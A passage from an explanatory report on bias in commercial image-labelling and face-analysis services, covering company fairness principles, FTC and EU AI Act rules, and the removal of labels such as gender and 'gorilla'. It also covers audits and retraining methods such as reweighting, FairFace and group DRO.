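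The fairness goals name only age, gender identity and ancestry, in a recommendation about how to identify people in North America. Google's old list doesn't use any of these terms, though it includes race and ethnicity, which overlap with ancestry.

Microsoft (2022) wrote that the procedure recorded the steps it had taken to improve its speech-to-text software, during which it learned to bring in experts early to understand why performance varied. It is unclear how much of the procedure is still in force. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft announced that it had re-engineered the standard over the past year. The new version separates rules for developing AI from rules for deploying it, and core requirements from those for particular situations such as agents. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and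 it lists "fair representation of people" among the subjects of its internal benchmarks. It also stresses performance across languages and cultures, so some of the concern with unequal service may have moved there. But in describing the new version, Microsoft doesn't make clear whether teams must still set a minimum for every group and a maximum gap.

### Two opposite criticisms

Critics often say that such principles are publicity, because a company can write, interpret and change them as it likes, and nobody outside can enforce them. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt developed this argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) by comparing AI with medicine, where ethical principles do seem to guide practice. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and owe duties to the patient. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles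 into decisions, and licensing bodies and courts that can punish them. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers had little of this. Google's revision supports his argument, since the company needed nobody's consent to drop a principle it had called a concrete standard.

An unenforceable principle may still change what a company does. Google's principle gave its reviewers new grounds for questioning a product, and the company cited it when it changed what Cloud Vision returns. A published commitment also gives journalists, employees and senators something to quote. But this argument is strongest for changes that cost the company little. Nothing in the text required Google to delay a profitable product over a gap in error rates.

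Other critics say the principles do too much. They argue that "unfair bias" is a political judgement that companies present as a technical one and impose on customers who don't share it. Google itself acknowledges that ideas of fairness differ across societies, which makes the objection hard to dismiss.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its text describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that includes manipulating how race and sex appear in a model's outputs, along with concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, as Google's Gemini had done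 in 2024. The order does not regulate what companies sell to customers other than federal agencies. A vision-language model that answers in text would probably count as a large language model, but an older classifier with a fixed list of labels would not.

One answer to this criticism is that leaving the data alone is also a choice. Someone decided to take ImageNet's categories from a dictionary that included slurs, and someone decided to keep only English captions. Those decisions carry over into models trained on the data and every product that uses those models. The order has a similar problem, because a government also takes a side when it lists which concepts make a model biased.

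The criticism is also much stronger for some kinds of bias than for others. People with different values will keep disagreeing about whether a service should label people by gender, or how varied a generated crowd should look. But a police system that returns the wrong person more often for Black women is making factual mistakes, and someone who cares only about truth has as much reason to fix them as someone who cares about equality. Principles that call both "unfair bias" make it easier to dismiss the factual mistakes along with the disputes over values.

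Specific, measurable commitments would answer the criticism that fairness principles are empty publicity, but they would expose a company to accusations of political bias. A short phrase like "avoid unfair bias" has the opposite effect. This may be part of the reason the lists of characteristics have disappeared, but Google did not explain why it dropped its own.

### False claims about bias: the IntelliVision case

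In the United States, a company's statements about bias must not deceive people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software was used in home security systems and smart-home touch panels. IntelliVision had advertised that the software worked with "zero gender or racial bias" and had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim. In NIST's tests, the error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms varied with people's sex and region of birth, and the algorithms were not among the hundred most accurate.

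The complaint also challenged IntelliVision's claim that it had trained its software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the images came from about 100,000 people, and the company had used software to make variants of those images. Variants can help a model handle changes in lighting or angle, but they add little to the range of faces in the training data, so the larger number would have misled a buyer about how well the data covered different groups.

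IntelliVision settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires reliable tests to support any such claim. IntelliVision paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first violation of this kind. Breaking the order could cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

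All five commissioners voted for the action. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair the following month, wrote separately that the case did not commit the agency to any definition of bias. People understand the word in different ways, and a company that doesn't specify which meaning it intends has to be able to support every reasonable one. This is hard to do because several of the usual definitions can't all hold at once when base rates differ between groups, so a company that advertises "zero bias" without explaining the term is usually claiming something impossible.

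"Zero gender or racial bias" is a factual claim that tests can refute, but a promise to "seek to avoid unjust impacts" is very hard to refute, and a company that makes no claim about bias can't make a false one. A law against false claims therefore punishes exaggeration, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep fairness principles vague. The order doesn't require IntelliVision's software to be equally accurate for everyone, so the company can sell a system with large gaps in accuracy as long as it doesn't misdescribe them.

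The FTC can sometimes act against what a company does, as well as what it claims, because Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices. In December 2023 it acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, that these were more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. The case was against a business that used face recognition, whereas fairness principles come from the companies that build such systems.

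### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union goes further and regulates the data. Article 10 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

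The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. They must suit the people, place and setting for which the provider intends the system. A collection of mostly American pictures might therefore be adequate for one purpose but not another.

To find out whether a system treats religious or ethnic groups differently, a provider needs to know who belongs to each group, but European privacy law restricts the use of this information. Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes an exception when there is no other effective way to detect and correct bias. Providers may then process sensitive personal data under strict conditions, such as deleting it afterwards.

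Like Microsoft's standard, Article 10 specifies no metric and no maximum gap. It also concerns the data more than the results, and balanced data can still produce unequal results. The face recognition model that Neto and colleagues trained on groups of equal size was still less accurate for some of them. Other parts of the Act partly address results. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 13 requires a system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups.

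Unlike any company principle, the Act can be enforced by outsiders. National authorities can demand documents and order a system off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most providers will assess their own compliance at first. An independent body must assess some biometric systems, including face recognition used to identify people at a distance, unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards.

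The main limit of Article 10 is that it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people by sensitive traits, as well as many systems used in hiring, education, policing and border control. The biometric list doesn't include general image-labelling services or systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Article 10 therefore doesn't apply if a labelling service returns "kitchen" for a portrait of a congresswoman, but it could apply if an employer's recruitment software used the same model to assess candidates.

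The other limit is when the rules take effect. The rules for systems classed as high-risk because of their use were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards meant to define phrases such as "sufficiently representative" were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for these systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. On that timetable, no company has to comply with Article 10 before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

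Providers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini have lighter duties, which started to apply in August 2025. They have to keep technical documentation that covers, where applicable, the methods they used to detect identifiable biases in their data. They must give it to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

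## Removing labels, changing thresholds and withdrawing products

Google announced in a release note dated 19 February 2020 that Cloud Vision would replace labels such as "man" and "woman" with a non-gendered label such as "person". No law required the change. Google said it made the change because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and because it wanted to follow its principle on unfair bias. It emailed developers at about the same time, and PetaPixel's *Google’s AI Will No Longer Tag Photos with Gender* describes a test the day after the email, when the change had already taken effect.

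Companies have also responded to complaints about bias by changing the score required for a label to be applied, or by withdrawing a product. These steps are quicker than collecting new training data, but they can leave most of what a model has learned unchanged.

### Two arguments for removing "man" and "woman"

Google's explanation combines two arguments that call for different remedies. The first is that the system makes mistakes. PetaPixel attributed the bias to "flawed training data". A system trained on such data learns a narrow range of appearances for men and women, and misgenders anyone outside it. If that were the only problem, Google could collect better data and restore the labels once the error rate was low enough. The second argument is that gender isn't visible, in which case Google should remove the labels however good the data are.

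Appearance can't establish a person's gender, or certain other traits, so more training photographs would correct only some of the mistakes. The added photographs would help with people who were rare in the training data, but not with people who look like most people of another gender. The service would have to ask those people their gender or leave the label out.

Google's claim that gender can't be inferred from appearance is too strong if taken literally. In a 2019 test by Scheuerman and colleagues, commercial services gave the matching gender label to about 98% of people who had tagged themselves #woman or #man, so appearance is good evidence of gender for most people. A more defensible claim is that appearance isn't conclusive, and that a label presents a guess about a stranger as a fact, even if such labels are usually right.

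The objection to gender labels also applies to emotions, which Cloud Vision's face analysis still estimates. You can't tell for certain what someone feels from their face either. Google could reply that it is only describing a visible expression, but it names the fields after feelings such as joy and sorrow.

A policy fellow at Mozilla called the move "very positive", while a developer whose software it affected complained about political correctness. Scheuerman told VentureBeat he was excited to see Google take the politics of classification seriously, and that he thought the company wanted to set itself apart from its competitors.

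Others wanted Google to go further. In Business Insider's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020), the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock argued that all labels on people should be "opt-in, consensual, and revokable". That could work in a private photo library, where users can ask their friends for consent. An image-labelling service mostly receives pictures of people who don't know it is processing them, so a strict opt-in rule would probably prevent it from labelling almost anyone, even as a "person".

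### What Cloud Vision returned in 2021

In 2022, an outside study, *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* (Barlas, Krahn and colleagues), compared the labels that five services gave 597 portraits in October 2018 and August 2021. The people pictured had reported their own gender and race, and the team had used the same portraits in its work on backgrounds.

Google's service used seven labels for gender or age on these portraits in 2018 and none in 2021. It had also dropped "beauty", its only value judgement about someone's looks. Google had removed the gender labels, as it had announced, and had gone further by removing the age labels too.

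However, none of the 597 portraits received the promised replacement label, "person", although Google's service had used it in 2018. New labels included "human body", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "cornrows", along with many words for clothing. The number of different labels rose from 47 to 66.

The 2020 decision may not have caused all of this, because Google had replaced the whole labelling model in between. The new model became the default in December 2020, according to its release notes. They describe it as a newer version with the same interface and don't list any labels it gained or lost, so "person" may have disappeared then rather than in February. Barlas and colleagues point out that the label may also still exist but score too low on plain portraits to appear.

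They also measured how much each service's labels for the same portrait had changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no labels in common). Google's average was 0.014, level with Microsoft's and well below Clarifai's 0.066. The measure gives little weight to labels that a service attaches to almost everyone, so it may understate the loss of a word like "person". Even so, the low score suggests that Google's service described these people much as before, apart from the deleted words.

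A test published about six months after the labels were removed gives more direct evidence that the model still responded to gender. Wiggers (2020), in *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs*, reports that data scientists at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson tested the services of Google, Microsoft and IBM on self-portraits of people in face masks. The services more often mistook the masks for "duct tape" or "fashion accessories" on women, and for "beards" or "facial hair" on men.

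Removing gender labels from a model's output doesn't change what the model has learned. Even a new model trained without those labels will learn how men and women tend to look if that helps it predict "beard" or "lipstick".

Google announced another labelling model in August 2024 and scheduled the old one for removal by early 2025. Its release notes do not mention a return of the gender labels. There seems to be no published test of the current model on portraits, so it is unclear whether it returns "person" for them, though any customer could check by uploading a few photographs.

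### The services that kept their gender labels

Of the five companies, only Google announced a specific change to its labels. The others kept labelling people by gender, and Barlas and colleagues checked how accurately they did so, again by comparing feminine with masculine labels. The table gives the percentage of women and men whose labels matched the gender they reported.

| Service | Women, 2018 | Women, 2021 | Men, 2018 | Men, 2021 |
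|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 87 | 43 | 23 | 82 |
| Clarifai | 41 | 58 | 100 | 99 |
| Imagga | 0.3 | 3 | 98 | 99 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 6 | 98 | 99 |

Microsoft's results imply that in 2021 its service labelled about 150 of the 307 women as men and gave most of the others no clear gender. The photos are sharp, front-facing portraits, so the case for removing gender labels also rests on errors about people whose gender is easy to see.

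A small change in vocabulary can greatly affect a service's results. In 2018, Amazon's service used four feminine labels and one masculine label on the portraits. By 2021 it had added "boy", and it identified far more men and far fewer women. It gave most of the women it missed no clear gender label, rather than a masculine one. Barlas and colleagues suggest that Amazon may have been trying to balance its results, but an outside test can't establish a motive. Amazon's and Clarifai's services were both less likely to identify a Black person's gender correctly.

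Like gender labels, labels for attractiveness went beyond what the portraits showed. In 2021 Clarifai's service attached words like "beautiful" or "sexy" to 99% of the portraits, and Imagga's did so to 94%. Both used such words more for women than for men. Between 2018 and 2021, Clarifai dropped "attractive" but added "beautiful" and "charming".

Amazon's service stopped returning "afro hairstyle" and "mohawk" during the same period that Google's began returning "cornrows". It is hard to say which company chose better. Barlas and colleagues see these labels as racially loaded, and a service that labels Black people's hair more often than other people's would single them out. But a service that has no label for a common Black hairstyle leaves out something that may matter to the person in the picture, which comes close to what Katzman and colleagues call erasing.

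### Gorillas in Google Photos

In 2015, soon after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

Journalists have since tested the app twice. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) used 40,000 images that included many animals. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) used 44 images. The table shows the results of each test's searches for primates that were in its images.

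| Search word | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | No results | No results |
| Chimpanzee | No results | No results |
| Monkey | No results | No results |
| Baboon | Found | No results |
| Orangutan | Found | No results |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

In 2018 a spokesperson confirmed that Google was blocking the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" in Google Photos. By 2023 the block was broader, and another spokesperson said that the app would not label anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had nearly the same gaps, and Apple declined to comment.

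Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended removing the label, "at least for a while". She argued that people seldom need to find a gorilla and that a single mistake can do great social damage. The app's size supports her point. Shah (2026) reports in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* that it has over 1.5 billion monthly users and trillions of files. A model that mistook a person for a gorilla in one photograph in a billion would make about 1,000 such mistakes per trillion photographs. Deleting the label would prevent all of them, which no realistic amount of training could do.

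Still, this case differs from the removal of "man" and "woman", because a photograph does show whether its subject is a gorilla. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Google can fix both problems, and says it has diversified its image datasets since then, but users can't see whether the fix worked while the labels stay off.

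When The New York Times gave Google Lens, an image search tool, a photo of a gorilla, Lens returned pictures of other gorillas without naming the animal. This suggests that the underlying model could recognise a gorilla, but it doesn't show that the model would never mistake a person for one, which was the error Google was worried about. The newspaper also reports, from a person familiar with the incident, that in internal tests years later Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals. Google fixed the problem before releasing the feature to customers, but blocking words in Photos had not prevented the same mistake in another product.

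It is unclear whether the block still exists in 2026. Search in Google Photos now runs partly on Gemini, and Shah reports complaints that it has trouble finding a monkey at the zoo. But users complain about many failed searches, so the search may just be unreliable in general. Museum of Failure's *Google Photos* states that the block remained nearly a decade later, but doesn't describe a test.

Google Photos still blocks some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that in August, searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing in either the Gemini version or the older search, while "hemp" brought up the same pictures. Deleting an entry from a fixed vocabulary removes it completely, but when a model can process free wording, a company that blocks a search word has to think of every synonym.

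### A thermometer labelled "gun"

In April 2020, six weeks after Google removed the gender labels, Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* described two experiments in which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch gave Cloud Vision pictures of hand-held thermometers. In the first, the service returned "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person. In the second, the group took a picture of a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand, which Cloud Vision had also labelled "gun", and laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand. The service then returned "monocular".

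The "gun" label was gone within three days. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, apologised and called the result unacceptable. She said the service had mislabelled some objects as firearms "across a range of skin tones", and that Google had adjusted the confidence scores and found "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who studied bias in automated systems, tried several images and concluded that the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased, and that only more rigorous testing could show whether it was biased.

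The overlay experiment and Google's denial are compatible. The experiment shows that changing the colour of the hand changed the label in one picture. The overlay also altered contrast and edges, so skin colour may not be the whole explanation even for that picture. A claim about bias concerns many pictures. A test could use 200 photographs of people holding drills, thermometers and hairdryers, each in a version with darker skin and a version with lighter skin. In some pairs, only one version might be labelled "gun". If there are 14 such pairs, and it is the darker version in 7 and the lighter version in the other 7, the system is inaccurate but not biased by this test. If the split is 13 to 1, it is biased. AlgorithmWatch had far too few pictures to distinguish bias from general inaccuracy, and Google gave no figures from its own investigation.

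Changing the scores or the threshold can hide such a bias without reducing it. Suppose a service applies the label "gun" at a score of 0.6 or higher, and a thermometer scores 0.7 in a dark-skinned hand and 0.5 in a light-skinned one. Only the image with the dark-skinned hand gets the label. If the company raises the threshold to 0.8, neither image does, but the difference of 0.2 remains. Another object that scores 0.85 in the dark-skinned hand and 0.65 in the light-skinned one would still be labeled only in the first. In the UK police test, a higher threshold reduced false matches for everyone, but the ratio of the rate for Black people to the rate for White people grew from about 4 to more than 100.

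Under the new setting, a real gun that is half hidden or badly lit may score too low to get the label. Google didn't say how many real firearms its service would miss, or whether it would miss them more often for some groups. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, told Kayser-Bril that schools, concert halls and supermarkets in the United States used weapon recognition tools that could easily have the same biases. Missed guns and false alarms are both serious in these places.

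A year later, in May 2021, Kayser-Bril reported in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that another Cloud Vision label suggested the same kind of problem. The service had labelled dark-skinned cartoon characters "Mammal" but not similar characters with lighter skin. In most further tests, a dark overlay on a character's skin was enough to produce an animal label. Apple's software labelled the dark-skinned characters "Animal", but it had also given that label to photographs of a white colleague's children.

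The label "mammal" is true of every person, so no accuracy check would catch it. Frey again called the result unacceptable, cited Google's principle on unfair bias and said that several teams were investigating. Three months later, Barlas and colleagues found "mammal" among the labels for their portraits of real people. They don't report who received it, so we can't tell from their audit whether skin colour still played a part.

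### Microsoft's retirement of gender, age and emotion

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotions, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers could not use these features from that day, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft wrote that experts inside and outside the company had noted that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, and had doubted that a link between an expression and a feeling holds across regions and demographic groups.

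For traits other than emotion, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* mainly warns that customers could misuse the predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Unlike Google's argument, this one would apply even if the predictions were always right. For example, an employer who wants to reject women can do so more easily with an accurate gender classifier than with a poor one.

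Smiles and facial hair are slightly odd entries on Microsoft's list. Both are plainly visible, so they can't be there for the same reason as emotion or gender. Perhaps Microsoft thought customers would use smiles to guess moods and facial hair to guess gender, but it didn't explain.

The two companies' changes hardly overlapped. Google removed gender from its general image labels but kept emotion in its face analysis. Microsoft removed both gender and emotion from its face analysis but didn't mention general image labels in its announcement. The 2021 audit had found that Microsoft's general labels described about half of the women as men.

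VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* quotes one commentator who called Microsoft's decision "very responsible". But Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought Microsoft had acted simply because it might have no control over how customers used the technology.

Microsoft also restricted face recognition to customers whose purpose it had approved. It left basic face detection, including checks for blur, glasses and head position, open to everyone. After finding that poor pictures had caused some errors that had looked like unfairness, it added a tool that warns when a photograph is too dark or blurred to match reliably. Microsoft acknowledged that poor pictures can be more common in certain groups. Unlike deleting a label, the tool addresses a cause of unequal errors.

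### Blind users and the exception for Seeing AI

Microsoft stopped selling technology that infers gender, age and emotion, but kept it for "controlled accessibility scenarios". It named Seeing AI, its app for blind and low-vision people, as one product that would keep using the technology.

There is a good argument for keeping gender and age labels in apps that describe people to blind users. A sighted person who enters a room sees who is there, including their apparent gender and age, and often acts on that impression. A blind person who relies on an app gets only the words it provides. If a company removes these labels in the name of fairness, it reduces blind people's access to ordinary information in order to protect another group from wrong labels.

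The exception is still hard to reconcile with Google's reasoning. If appearance can't settle a person's gender, it can't do so in an app for blind users either, and if the app calls a trans man a woman, the user may address him as one. A sighted stranger could make the same mistake, but would probably treat the impression as a guess. An app could instead describe what is visible, such as long hair and a beard, and leave the conclusion to the user. Microsoft gave no figures on how often Seeing AI gets gender wrong, which makes it harder to judge whether the exception is worthwhile.

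Google announced no such exception for Cloud Vision. An app for blind people that had used it to tell a man from a woman in a photograph lost that information in February 2020, as did every other customer. The missing "person" label could matter even more, because a user who hears "human body" and "mammal" has to work out that somebody is in the picture. Developers can work around this with the separate face detection feature, which still reports faces, but only if they notice that the label is gone.

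### IBM's exit from face recognition

IBM withdrew a whole product line. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reports that on 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Krishna wrote that IBM opposed any use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He sent the letter during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd.

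IBM's classifier had misgendered 34.7% of darker-skinned women in "Gender Shades". Withdrawing it ended those errors for IBM's customers but didn't produce a more accurate classifier, and customers who still wanted a classifier could buy one from another company. The withdrawal was probably not expensive. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* cites TechCrunch's suggestion that face recognition had brought IBM little if any revenue.

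Three years later IBM won a face-matching contract for the Home Office's Biometrics Matcher Platform, and the award notice was published on 21 July (Home Office, 2023). According to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*, the contract is worth £54.7 million and covers immigration controls, passports and visas, and police investigations. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* presented it as a return to a market IBM had said it was leaving.

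In WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023), IBM says the work is "consistent with our 2020 commitment", while Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International warns about its effect on people's rights in immigration enforcement. Whether the work is consistent depends largely on what "general purpose" means in that commitment. If it means software that any developer can buy, the commitment doesn't cover a system built for one government. But police searches of large face collections were central to the concerns in Krishna's letter, and few readers in 2020 would have guessed that the wording allowed them. Fairness principles have a similar problem, because IBM both wrote the commitment and interprets it.

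### What customers and auditors lose

Some people gain from these changes, so not every one is levelling down. After February 2020 Cloud Vision no longer labelled people "man" or "woman", so it stopped mislabelling non-binary people, whom it had never been able to label correctly. Trans men were also spared an error rate of around 30%, judging by the 2019 test of other services. The change hurts everyone who relied on a label that was usually right, such as a historian sorting an archive of photographs or a charity counting how often women appear in its brochures.

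Whether the benefits of gender labels outweigh the harms depends on the use. In targeted advertising, a wrong label insults some people, while a correct one mostly benefits the advertiser. For the charity, a few wrong labels hardly matter, but without any labels it would have to count by hand or switch to a less careful company's classifier. Because Google's customers all share one label vocabulary, Google had to make the same decision for all of them.

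When a service removes gender labels, auditors can no longer measure their accuracy, but they can still test whether its other labels differ between women and men if they have reliable information about each person's gender. Barlas and colleagues had to leave Google out of their analysis of gender accuracy because it no longer provided gender labels. They could still have tested Google's other labels, since they knew each person's gender from the portrait collection. Schwemmer and colleagues did this with "hairstyle" and "smile", using public information about members of Congress. A service's own gender labels would be a poor source for such a test anyway.

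The loss is greater for researchers who study millions of web images of people who have not stated their gender. They depend on software to guess it, as the audit of LAION-5B did, and when careful companies withdraw their classifiers, researchers have to use the ones that remain. Those may be no better, and the people who run them may know less about their errors.

Unannounced changes are another obstacle. Google told its customers that it was removing "man" and "woman", but its release notes don't mention the disappearance of age labels or of "person", or the arrival of "mammal". A developer who tested Cloud Vision in 2019 and found it acceptable would have had to test it again to learn that it now described people differently. Barlas and colleagues argue that companies should tell the public about such changes and that outside auditors should be required to test the services regularly.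 An easy first step would be to publish a list of the labels that each new model adds and drops. The list wouldn't show when a model applies an existing label to different people, which can only be found by running the same photographs through the service again.

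## Rebuilding the data and the training method

A company can retrain the model instead of removing a label or raising a confidence threshold. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ released new gender classifiers within months of "Gender Shades", the audit in which their products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits of members of parliament through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested two products the first audit had not covered, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small face recognition company. The table gives error rates as percentages.

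| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 | – | 6.6 |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 | – | 8.7 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points at the three companies in the first audit, and no other group's error rate rose. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at all five companies.

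The portraits were the same in both years, so the way cameras expose darker skin can't have been an insurmountable obstacle in 2017. Statements from IBM and Microsoft suggest that the companies relied mainly on more varied training data. Neither said exactly what data it had added, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of other changes.

The results suggest that public audits work, at least on the companies they name. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once in the first audit helped, since none wanted to be the last to respond. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products may have started out worse and improved just as fast. Amazon also objected that the audit tested face analysis rather than face recognition and used an old version of its software.

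A company can also improve on a test without improving as much elsewhere. The auditors had not released their portraits, so IBM built its own copy of the set from the description in their paper. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. The rates differed largely because IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99%. Progress on gender classification had also not solved the problem in face recognition, where NIST still found large gaps in false positives between demographic groups when it tested 189 algorithms in 2019.

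### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting gives every group the same influence on training, however few images it supplies. If there are K groups and L₁ to L_K are the average errors within them, training minimises

L = (1/K) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K)

In the earlier example with a 90/10 split, this is enough for training to produce the rule that serves the smaller group better. Resampling has much the same effect without changing the formula. The training program draws images from the smaller group more often, which in that example means drawing each one nine times as often as an image from the larger group.

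Developers can also define groups by both a trait and a label, such as sex and hair color, which helps against spurious correlations. Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. If blond men, dark-haired men, blond women and dark-haired women each get a quarter of the total weight, each image of a blond man counts about 29 times as much as the average image.

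Neither method adds new faces. Once a network has memorised those 1,387 photographs, training on them 29 times as often teaches it little more about blond men.

### FairFace and balanced collections

Developers can collect new faces to build a more balanced dataset. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled 108,501 pictures, mostly from a public archive of Flickr photographs, with similar numbers from seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They first sampled 7,125 faces at random to learn the mix of people in each country's photographs. They then sampled more from countries that supplied the missing groups, and stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. Three crowd workers judged each person's race, gender and age, and the researchers accepted a label if at least two workers agreed.

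Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same type of network on FairFace and on three older collections, then tested the models on faces from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests. The FairFace model's accuracy in labeling gender differed by less than one percentage point between men and women, and between white and non-white people. The model trained on LFWA+, the smallest of the older collections, had a gap of 32 percentage points between men and women. A model trained on only 9,000 FairFace images still did better than one trained on CelebA, which has about 200,000, so the variety of the faces mattered more than their number.

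Crowd workers from the same marketplace labelled both FairFace and the new test images, which may have favoured the FairFace model. FairFace is also balanced only across the seven groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found so few, and Matias and colleagues later found that FairFace still has few people with skin tones in the darker half of the Monk scale.

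### Training for the worst-off group

Reweighting fixes each group's influence in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts it during training so that the network always works hardest on the group it is failing most. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max( L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_K(θ) )

The training program gives each group g a weight q_g and repeats two steps. First, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's error and η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Then it changes the model's parameters to reduce the weighted error q₁L₁ + … + q_K L_K. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and errors of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 1, the weights become 0.31 and 0.69 after one round.

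*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this on hair colour in CelebA, with the four groups described above. The table shows the percentage of new photographs classified correctly.

| Training settings | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
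| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Training stopped early | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard settings, group DRO did not help. Both networks fitted nearly every training image, including those of the worst-off group, so every L_g was close to zero and there was no worst group to favour. The method worked only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. The network then made some mistakes on the training images. Ordinary training left these mistakes in the rare group, while group DRO spread them across groups and lowered average accuracy by two or three points.

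### Hiding the group from the model

Adversarial training tries to remove information about the group from the features a network uses. A second network, the adversary, receives those features and tries to guess the person's group. The two have opposing goals:

Adversary: minimise L_group

Main network: minimise L_label − λ × L_group

L_label is the error in predicting the label, L_group is the adversary's error in predicting the group, and λ sets how much weight the main network's training puts on increasing L_group. If training succeeds, the features still predict the label, but the adversary can do no better than chance.

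Training a network so that an adversary can't predict gender from its features can conflict with the network's task. Most people with beards are men, so features that reliably identify beards also help predict gender. The network can remove all gender information only by becoming worse at finding beards. Even if one adversary fails to predict gender, a more powerful one might still succeed.

### Synthetic images and guessed labels

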